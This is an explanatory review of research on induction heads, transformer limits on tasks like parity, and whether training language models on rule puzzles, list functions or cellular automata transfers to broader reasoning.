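Ordinary text repeats itself. An article that mentions San Francisco once will probably mention it again, and a model that can copy "Francisco" after the second "San" will predict the text better. Fittschen and colleagues measured how much this ability helps early in training.

Researchers trained models with 127 million parameters on up to 100 million words, then erased the parts tied to particular tokens and trained the rest on new English text. They compared these models with ones that started from random parameters, using perplexity, which is e raised to the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives each correct token. Lower perplexity is better. After 10 million words of the new text, perplexity was up to 45% lower for models first trained on English, 35% lower for those first trained on German and 37% lower for those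 first trained on Turkish.

The experiments also used two artificial sources of training data. One was English text with every word replaced by its part of speech, such as noun or verb, and it lowered perplexity by up to 20%. The other consisted of matching brackets and lowered perplexity by up to 11%. Models trained on English or on parts of speech formed induction heads in the first stage, but the model trained on brackets didn't. So a model can form this circuit without training on code or even words.

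To find out which parts of the English model gave it the advantage, the researchers moved some of them into a random model. They also replaced the same parts of the English model with random parameters. The table shows how much of the advantage remained after 30 million words of the new text.

| Parts | Moved into a random model | Replaced in the English model |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | 14% | 30% |
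| First layer and 2 previous-token heads | 64% | 28% |
| First layer and 4 induction heads | 39% | 14% |
| First layer and all 6 of these heads | 79% | 6% |
| First layer and 6 random heads | 37% | 28% |

A handwritten circuit with no copied parameters worked as well as the full English model. It reached a perplexity of 70.5, against 70.9 for the full model and 88.4 for a random start. The advantage over a random start therefore came from the circuit's function, not from hidden knowledge of English.

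The models that started from random parameters formed their own induction heads after 15 to 30 million words, so the lead from English shrank to only about 1% after 300 million words. Talkie's 260 billion training tokens should therefore be far more than it needed to form induction heads. But Fittschen and colleagues measured only perplexity, so their results don't show whether induction heads make a model better at few-shot tasks.

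The circuit also takes longer to form when the model sees longer text at once. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) found that the training time needed grows with the square of the text's length, at least in a simplified transformer on a minimal task, so doubling the length would make the circuit take about four times as long to form.

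### Does extra practice at copying help?

If induction heads drive few-shot learning, practice at copying might improve it. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tested this with models of 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. They added short snippets to the Pile, each with 20 random tokens followed by the same tokens in either the same or reverse order. At first, each piece of ordinary text had a 50% chance of coming with a snippet, and this chance fell steadily to zero by the end of training. Models of the same size were trained with the same amount of computation. The comparison model was trained only on the Pile, which still included code.

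The table gives accuracy for the largest models, with ten examples in the prompt.

| Task | No snippets | Same order | Reversed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First of three items | 69.4% | 52.4% | 46.0% | 54.1% |
| First of five items | 55.5% | 42.6% | 32.7% | 42.1% |
| Middle of three items | 4.2% | 6.0% | 5.0% | 4.9% |
| Last of three items | 4.4% | 5.4% | 5.0% | 5.2% |
| Length of a word | 12.8% | 13.3% | 13.6% | 12.6% |
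| Average of 19 tasks | 20.0% | 15.2% | 14.7% | 14.9% |

Copying practice didn't help here. Sabry and Belz conclude that strengthening a circuit doesn't make a model rely on it. At the two smaller sizes, the snippets made induction heads appear in earlier layers without consistently improving few-shot accuracy. At 1 billion parameters, however, the model trained without snippets had both stronger induction heads and better scores, so the largest difference in the study is compatible with induction heads being useful. The snippets also replaced some ordinary text and made the models slightly worse at predicting such text, which may have lowered their scores.

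Removing the strongest induction heads from the largest model without snippets cut its average by about a fifth, while removing the same number of random heads cut it by 4%. Sabry and Belz didn't exclude heads that also carried function vectors, so this result doesn't contradict Yin and Steinhardt.

The models may succeed at "first item" without inferring the rule from the examples. When Sabry and Belz shuffled the answers in the examples, the largest model without snippets still picked the first of three items 54.9% of the time, so it seems to have chosen that item largely by default. On "last item", it scored far below the 33% expected from choosing at random.

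Even the models whose training included reversed snippets barely developed heads for backward copying. No head in any of the main models scored above about 0.04 for backward copying on a scale from 0 to 1. However, the test sequences repeated tokens only in their original order, so the test could have missed a head that becomes active only during reversal.

### Predicting without stating the rule

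A model could also predict well without representing the whole rule. *Beyond Prediction* (Liu, Wan and Liu, 2026) tested this with 48 rules about objects that have seven or eight attributes, each low, medium or high. A rule might specify levels for certain attributes and require an object to match all of them, only one, or some minimum number. Four models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, including Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, saw 100 or 200 labelled examples, enough to identify the rule uniquely.

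When the models labelled new objects directly, they were right 67% to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When they stated a rule and the researchers applied it, accuracy was only 50% to 63%. Given only the examples, no model stated the whole rule correctly more than 6% of the time for any type of rule. The models usually listed nearly all the attributes as relevant, although no rule used more than four.

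Liu and colleagues also gave the models parts of the answer. Accuracy rose sharply when they supplied both the relevant attributes and the required levels, but for two of the three types of rule, this is the whole answer. In a more revealing test, they added one wrong level for each attribute, which the models could have corrected from the examples. For rules where only one attribute had to match, the share of correct rules fell from 81–100% to 0–38%.

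The gap between predicting and stating has at least two possible explanations. A model may use a rule that it can't state, or it may compare the new object with similar examples without forming a rule. With seven attributes there are only 2,187 possible objects, so 200 examples often include a close match. The study didn't examine the models' internals, so it can't distinguish between these explanations. Training on both stating rules and predicting closed the gap. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters then stated 97% of new rules correctly and labelled 98% of new objects correctly.

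### Parity with and without written steps

A transformer runs a fixed number of layers for each token it writes, whereas a loop in an ordinary program can run for as long as the input requires. This difference matters little for many list functions, because the answer is also a list. To reverse fifty elements, a model writes fifty tokens and runs all its layers for each one. Parity has a one-symbol answer, so a model that answers immediately has to do all the work in one pass through its layers.

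Take the string 10110, which has three 1s, so its parity is 1. One method combines neighbouring bits, writing 1 if they differ and 0 if they match:

- 1 0 1 1 0 becomes 1 0 0, with the last bit carried over.
- 1 0 0 becomes 1 0.
- 1 0 becomes 1.

A string of n bits takes log₂ n rounds, rounded up. If each layer could do one round, 12 layers could handle strings of up to 4,096 bits.

Another method is to count the 1s. An attention head that gives every bit the same weight computes the average, which here is 3/5 = 0.6. The later layers then have to turn this into "odd". With 1,000 bits, an average of 0.500 means even, 0.501 means odd and 0.502 means even, so the model has to detect smaller differences as the string grows.

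With written steps, each step is easy. The model writes down the parity so far, then updates it with the next bit.

| Step | Parity so far | Next bit | Model writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Every step uses only two bits, however long the string is, but finding the right bit each time and avoiding mistakes becomes harder on longer strings.

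### What the theorems assume

Michael Hahn proved in 2020 that, in a transformer with a fixed number of layers, changing one input symbol changes the output by at most a constant divided by the input's length. Flipping any bit reverses the parity, so the probability the model assigns to the right answer must fall towards 50% as strings get longer. The proof assumes that the model can't magnify small differences without limit.

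Real transformers include a rescaling step, called layer normalisation, that can break this assumption. In 2022, David Chiang and Peter Cholak constructed a two-layer transformer that computes parity correctly for strings of any length. With layer normalisation, it can also assign high probability to the correct answer. A transformer can therefore compute parity in one pass. But Chiang and Cholak chose the parameters by hand, and their construction doesn't show that training on text would find them.

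In 2023, William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved a broader limit for transformers with a fixed number of layers and numerical precision that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. A fixed-depth circuit can compute anything such a transformer computes in one pass, provided the circuit's parts can count how many of their inputs are 1. This limit allows parity but probably rules out following an arbitrarily long series of swaps among five objects, based on the unproven assumption that two classes of circuits, TC⁰ and NC¹, are different.

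In later work, they proved that writing intermediate steps removes much of this limit. A transformer that can write enough intermediate tokens can simulate a Turing machine step by step, so it can run any P3 program that stops. The proof shows only that suitable parameters exist, not that a trained model has them or will write the right steps.

These limits all concern inputs of unlimited length, so none of them prevents a transformer from handling the short lists in the List Functions dataset. When a model fails on one of these lists, the cause is more likely what it learned in training than a limit of the architecture.

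## Does skill on these tasks carry over to other reasoning?

In experiments so far, skill on these tasks has carried over only a little. Models that do well on rule puzzles tend to do well on other reasoning tests too, but training a model on such puzzles has usually raised its other scores by just a few percentage points, and has sometimes lowered them. Training on abstract tasks seems to help more when it comes before any training on ordinary text.

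### Correlation and transfer

Wu and colleagues found a correlation between how well models follow tag systems and how well they score in mathematics and science. This does not show transfer, which would mean that practising these tasks makes a model better at other reasoning.

A common cause can produce such a correlation without any transfer. Suppose that a model's general quality, which depends on its size and training data, has a correlation of 0.9 with its score on list functions and 0.8 with its score in mathematics. If nothing else links the two scores, the correlation between them is:

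0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72

Training one of these models on thousands of list functions raises its list score but leaves its mathematics score unchanged, because the model's general quality stays the same.

To choose a model to study, Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, gave three models the same training on puzzles about strings of digits. Llama 3.1 8B ended at 27% and Qwen2.5 7B at about 91%, while Qwen3 4B had reached 98% after only 20 training steps. Most of the gap must come from differences between the models before this training. Size wasn't the main reason, since the smallest model did best.

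To show transfer, researchers have to train a model on the puzzles and compare its scores on other reasoning tasks with those of the same model before that training. A better comparison is with a copy that had the same amount of some other training, because almost any extra training can change a model's scores, for instance by teaching it to finish its answers in the right format.

A model can generalise within rule puzzles to new inputs, longer inputs, unfamiliar symbols or new kinds of rule. Generalising from puzzles to a mathematics exam is a bigger step than any of these.

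### Working back from output to input

In Pang and Wang's puzzles, the model gets the Python code of a function and one output, and has to find several inputs that produce that output. The model already has the rule, so the task is to apply it in reverse rather than to induce it.

One of the functions replaces each digit with the absolute difference between it and the next digit, wrapping around from the last digit to the first. If the output is 22, a two-digit input ab must satisfy |a − b| = 2, so 20, 31 and 42 all work. A model can derive this condition from the code, or guess whole strings and test them. Guessing can work here because 16 of the 100 two-digit strings are correct.

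Pang and Wang used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5 7B on 18 such functions. The outputs had four to six digits, and the model had to find two inputs for each. The model made several attempts at each problem, a program checked them, and training made the successful attempts more likely.

On six functions that it hadn't trained on, the model then scored about 91%. This tests generalisation to new kinds of rule, but only mildly, because the new functions use familiar ingredients such as running totals and differences between neighbours. The score stayed above 80% when the model had to find three to six inputs. It dropped further on outputs of six to ten digits, which test length generalisation, and fell to 6% on functions whose outputs are one digit longer or shorter than their inputs. (That last test seems to combine several changes. The one example that Pang and Wang print has a nine-digit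 output, asks for three inputs and uses remainders after division by 5.)

The model had also changed its method. On the familiar kind of problem, it derived most of the digits from the code 85% of the time. On the three hardest tests, it did so less than half the time and otherwise guessed whole strings, often until it ran out of space.

Mixing in functions with only one correct input helped. An example is "reverse the input and add 1 to every digit", where only 11 gives 22. Random guessing would take about 100 attempts to find it, compared with about six for the earlier function. Pang and Wang argue that training gives each step credit according to how much it improves the odds:

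credit for a step = chance of success after it − chance of success before it

Deriving a digit rules out many strings at once, which matters most when only one string is right. When training included equal numbers of both kinds of function, the model derived its answers on the length-changing functions 92% of the time, up from 48%, and its score rose from 6% to 25%. Two repeats gave similar results. Adding more functions of the original kind didn't help, so variety alone doesn't explain the gain. Even at 25%, most of the required answers were wrong or missing, although the puzzles were very close to the ones the model had practised.

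Pang and Wang also gave the models six mathematics tests, with no further training.

| Test | Score before training | Change in points, original functions | Change in points, both kinds of function |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 76.0% | +1.2 | −0.2 |
| Minerva-Math | 36.0% | −1.1 | +1.5 |
| OlympiadBench | 37.6% | +0.5 | +2.3 |
| AMC23 | 47.5% | +7.5 | +15.0 |
| AIME24 | 10.0% | 0 | +3.3 |
| AIME25 | 3.3% | −3.3 | +6.7 |
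| Average | 35.1% | +0.8 | +4.7 |

Nearly nine-tenths of the almost five-point gain in the last column comes from the three small tests at the bottom, which have 40, 30 and 30 questions. The model got nine more questions right in total on those three. On the three larger tests, its score changed by at most 2.3 points. The experiment also had no comparison model given the same amount of reinforcement learning on something unrelated. Pang and Wang say they aren't trying to show that string puzzles are good training for mathematics.

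### Single tasks and combined tasks

Xiang, Tang and colleagues (2026) did include a comparison with other training in *Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks*. They started with 300 small tasks, each with a program that computes the right answer, and joined them wherever one task's output could serve as another's input. Some of the combined problems required the model to carry out a chain of steps and report every intermediate result. If its first mistake came at step 4 of 6, it got credit for three steps, or half the reward.

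In other problems, the model had to find the order of the steps. Suppose a list starts as [3, 1, 2] and ends as [3, 2, 1], and the two steps are "reverse" and "sort from smallest to largest". Sorting first gives [1, 2, 3], and reversing that gives the right result. Reversing first and then sorting gives [1, 2, 3], which is wrong. Problems like this involve some inference, since the examples don't show the order directly.

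One copy of each model was trained on single tasks and another on combined tasks, with the same number of problems. The table shows their average scores on tests of coding, logic puzzles, long documents, following instructions and competition mathematics.

| Model | Before training | Single tasks | Combined tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 48.2 | 48.8 | 51.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 58.8 | 60.1 | 61.1 |
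| Qwen3-4B | 49.2 | 50.4 | 51.9 |

Training on single tasks raised scores on other tests by about one point, and training on combined tasks raised them by another one to two and a half. With Qwen3-4B, the copy trained on single tasks improved faster on its own training problems, but its average on the other tests soon stopped rising. Gains on the puzzles were therefore partly separate from gains in other reasoning. Training on combinations of just 50 tasks also worked slightly better than training on all 300 separately.

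However, the comparison wasn't quite equal. Each chain contained two to twelve tasks, so a model given the same number of combined problems carried out far more steps and wrote longer answers. Some of the advantage may come from that extra practice.

The logic puzzles included one that closely resembles the List Functions dataset. The model saw these four examples:

- [4, 34, 17, 7, 5] → [17, 7, 5]
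- [2, 42, 1, 7, 4, 4, 59, 3, 28, 72] → [7, 4, 4, 3, 28]
- [88, 8, 55, 12, 4, 2, 75] → [55, 12, 75]
- [18, 40, 35, 57, 18, 18, 33, 35, 35] → [35, 33, 35, 35]

The model then had to give the output for [46, 94, 66, 98, 66, 66], which is [66, 66, 66]. The copy trained on single tasks proposed that the rule keeps the last run of identical numbers. It applied this rule even after finding that the first example has no such run, and answered [66, 66]. The copy trained on combined tasks answered correctly. Xiang and colleagues present its response as a case of a model testing each idea against every example and finding the correct rule.

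The model gave the right answer but stated the wrong rule. It settled on keeping every copy of a repeated value, which would return an empty list for the first example. In the fourth, it would keep the three 18s, but the correct output has none. The rule "keep the numbers strictly between the first two elements" fits every case. It keeps the numbers between 4 and 34 in the first example and between 46 and 94 in the new case. The model checked more carefully than the other copy, since it rejected an earlier idea that failed the second example, but it didn't check its final rule. An exact-match score would count this as a success at rule induction.

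### From number sequences to detective stories

*Fundamental Reasoning Paradigms Induce Out-of-Domain Generalization in Language Models* (Cao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether practice at induction transfers. Its induction task is to continue a sequence such as 5, 10, 6, 12, 15, 30, 26, 52, 55, 110. The repeating pattern is to double, subtract 4, double and add 3, so the next number is 106. The paper also includes a deduction task, finding truth values that satisfy a logical formula, and an abduction task, working back from a conclusion to the facts that could explain it.

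Two larger "teacher" models wrote worked solutions, and two smaller models learned to imitate these solutions. The researchers then tested the smaller models on five tasks in ordinary English, including detective puzzles, logic problems and claims from Twitter and Wikipedia. The table shows the smaller models' average accuracy on the five tasks after training on number sequences, with Llama 3.3 70B as the teacher.

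| What the researchers trained | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 55.4% | 68.4% |
| Every parameter | 52.5% | 62.9% |
| Small add-on matrices | 53.6% | 57.5% |
| New layers | 57.6% | 66.0% |
| A second network in every other layer | 55.8% | 69.5% |

Only three of the eight trained versions beat the untrained model, by 0.4 to 2.2 points, while the worst scored almost 11 points lower. Deduction transferred slightly better, with best averages of 58.7% and 70.1%. Across all the kinds of training with this teacher, 12 of the 16 versions of Qwen3 8B did worse than the original. The largest gain Cao and colleagues report, 14.6 points, came from one version of Llama on one of the five tests, after training on abduction.

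The teacher may partly explain the losses in the table. It solved only 55% of the number sequences, fewer than the 67% that Qwen3 8B could already solve, and the researchers didn't remove its wrong solutions. Three of the four trained versions of Qwen3 got worse at the sequences, which only required generalising to new inputs of the same kind. With a better teacher, Qwen3's best score on the sequences rose to 77%. The losses are therefore weak evidence that skill at induction doesn't transfer, because most of those versions of Qwen3 hadn't gained the skill. Llama is a better test because its accuracy on sequences rose from 32% to between 53% and 59%. Its average on the English tasks moved by less than three points in either direction, but its scores on some individual tests changed more. Its accuracy at judging claims rose from 72% to as much as 80%, while its accuracy on detective puzzles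 fell from 29% to 25% or lower.

### Abstract procedures before language

All these experiments began with models already trained on a huge amount of text. Other researchers have instead trained new models on abstract procedures first and on language afterwards.

In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) used several tasks that are list functions: reversing, sorting or copying a list, deleting a given element, removing duplicates, and merging two lists. They also used bracket matching and Rule 110, which updates each bit in a row according to its neighbours.

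The first experiment used tiny two-layer models, which practiced on one task and then trained on a second. In the recall task, the model sees 30 labels, each with a value, and has to return the value for one of them. Practice with brackets raised accuracy on this task from about 10% to 98%. The table shows the effects of two other kinds of practice. The scores give credit for each correct digit or number, so they are more lenient than exact match.

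| First stage of training | Recall | Addition | Addition, digits reversed | Sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 59% | 76% | 83% |
| Removing duplicates | 19% | 53% | 45% | 94% |
| Removing duplicates, keeping only the attention layers | 89% | 81% | 54% | 98% |
| Rule 110 | 11% | 70% | 91% | 77% |
| Attention layers from removing duplicates, other layers from Rule 110 | 94% | 80% | 83% | 99% |

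Earlier training on removing duplicates helped with sorting, a different rule, but hurt both kinds of addition. Much of what the model had learned helped only when Jiang and colleagues kept its attention layers and reset the rest, which suggests that the other layers had learned patterns specific to the first task. The benefits disappeared when the researchers shuffled the symbols in the earlier training data, so they depended on the data's structure and not just on having some earlier training.

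These models were fully trained on the second task and tested on the same kind of items they were trained on. The results show that learning one rule can make another easier to learn, but the models weren't tested on longer inputs or on picking up a new rule from a few examples in a prompt.

After a short first stage of training on list operations, models needed 55% of the usual amount of web text to predict it equally well, 67% of the usual code and 86% of the usual mathematics. For web text, 2.1 million tokens of list operations replaced about 295 million tokens of text, or roughly 140 tokens of text for each token of list operations. More training on list operations wasn't always better, and sorting helped with prose but not with pure code. The improvements carried over to several language and programming tests and also appeared in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters.

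An earlier study, *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025), also moved attention layers and other layers separately. According to Fittschen and colleagues, it found that the useful part depends on which procedure the model learned first.

*Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) came closer to rule induction. Its data show a 12-by-12 grid of cells changing over time, with each cell in one of ten states. A small neural network with random parameters determines each cell's next state from the cell and its eight neighbours. Every sequence uses a new random network, so the model must infer the rule from the earlier grids to predict the later ones.

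After 164 million tokens of this, models trained on ordinary text ended with perplexity 4% to 6% lower than models that skipped the first stage, and matched those models' final performance 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast. They even beat models whose first stage was 1.6 billion tokens of English. The gains on reasoning tests were less consistent:

| Test | No first stage | Automata first |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K), 32 attempts | 36.6% | 37.9% |
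| A selection of BIG-bench tasks, four attempts | 25.9% | 36.5% |
| Python problems (HumanEval) | | no significant difference |

The BIG-bench gain is by far the largest, but part of it may come from guessing. A model that gets four attempts at a multiple-choice question can score higher by varying its guesses. Lee and colleagues adjusted the scores for guessing, though that may not remove this effect entirely.

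### Do the gains last?

The early advantage that Fittschen and colleagues traced to induction heads had almost vanished after 300 million words, because the other models had formed induction heads too. Starting with brackets gave a smaller initial advantage that lasted longer. At 300 million words, the bracket-trained model still had 3% lower perplexity than the model without a first stage, and it had overtaken the one that started with English.

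Fittschen and colleagues also describe two more sceptical studies from 2026. Riazhskykh and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment with brackets and found that the gain wasn't consistent across model sizes, languages and ways of splitting text into tokens. Stern and colleagues found that a first stage was no better than using the same computation to train on more natural language, and that its benefits depended on how the comparison model's starting parameters were set.

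Lee and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. The advantage from training on automata lasted through 98 billion tokens of text, though leading models are trained on far more. It was also larger for a model with 3 billion parameters than for one with 1.6 billion. The model trained on automata still did better when the comparison model was given better starting parameters. The results may disagree because brackets always follow the same rule, while each automaton has a new one, but nobody has tested this explanation.

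### General rule learning or a narrow skill?

Someone who thinks these tasks measure general rule learning would probably cite the automata first. The sequences contain no words, and there are too many rules to memorise, so a model can predict well only by inferring the rule from what came before. Training on them made models better at predicting web text, mathematics and code, which have no obvious connection to coloured grids. Most of the benefit was in the attention layers, which relate tokens to one another, rather than in the layers that researchers usually associate with stored facts. Ordinary reading also requires many small inductions, such as working out how a table is laid out or what an author's abbreviations mean. On this view, list functions require the same kind of induction without the subject matter, which makes them a better measure because a model can't substitute knowledge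 for inference.

A sceptic would reply that most of the difficulty in reasoning comes from the subject matter, which these tasks remove. In a list function, everything relevant is in the prompt, the examples are correct, an exact rule exists, and the answer is short. Reasoning about a disease or a broken engine has none of these advantages. When Qiu and colleagues corrupted one of the eight examples, some models lost more than half their score. The skill also transfers poorly between puzzles. Pang and Wang's model fell from 91% to 6% when the functions changed, and training a small model to remove duplicates made it worse at adding. Better text prediction could come from something simpler than rule learning. Models trained on automata had 22 times as many heads that behave like induction heads as untrained models, but untrained models have almost none, and training on ordinary text produces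 such heads too.

In models already trained on a lot of text, training on puzzles has produced small or uneven gains, which favours scepticism about whether the skill carries over. In the clearest test of induction, Llama became much better at number sequences, but its average on English tasks changed little because it gained on some and lost on others. Abstract practice seems to teach new models something general, but this may be mostly the ability to find and keep track of tokens, which any rule learner needs but which isn't the same as learning rules.

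A better experiment would separate those two abilities. Researchers could train one model to find list rules from examples and an identical model to apply the same rules when they are given, with the same lists and the same amount of training. Both would practise tracking tokens, but only the first would practise induction. If the first model did better at a task such as working out the grammar of an unfamiliar language from a few imperfect sentences, that would be good evidence that training on list functions teaches general rule learning.
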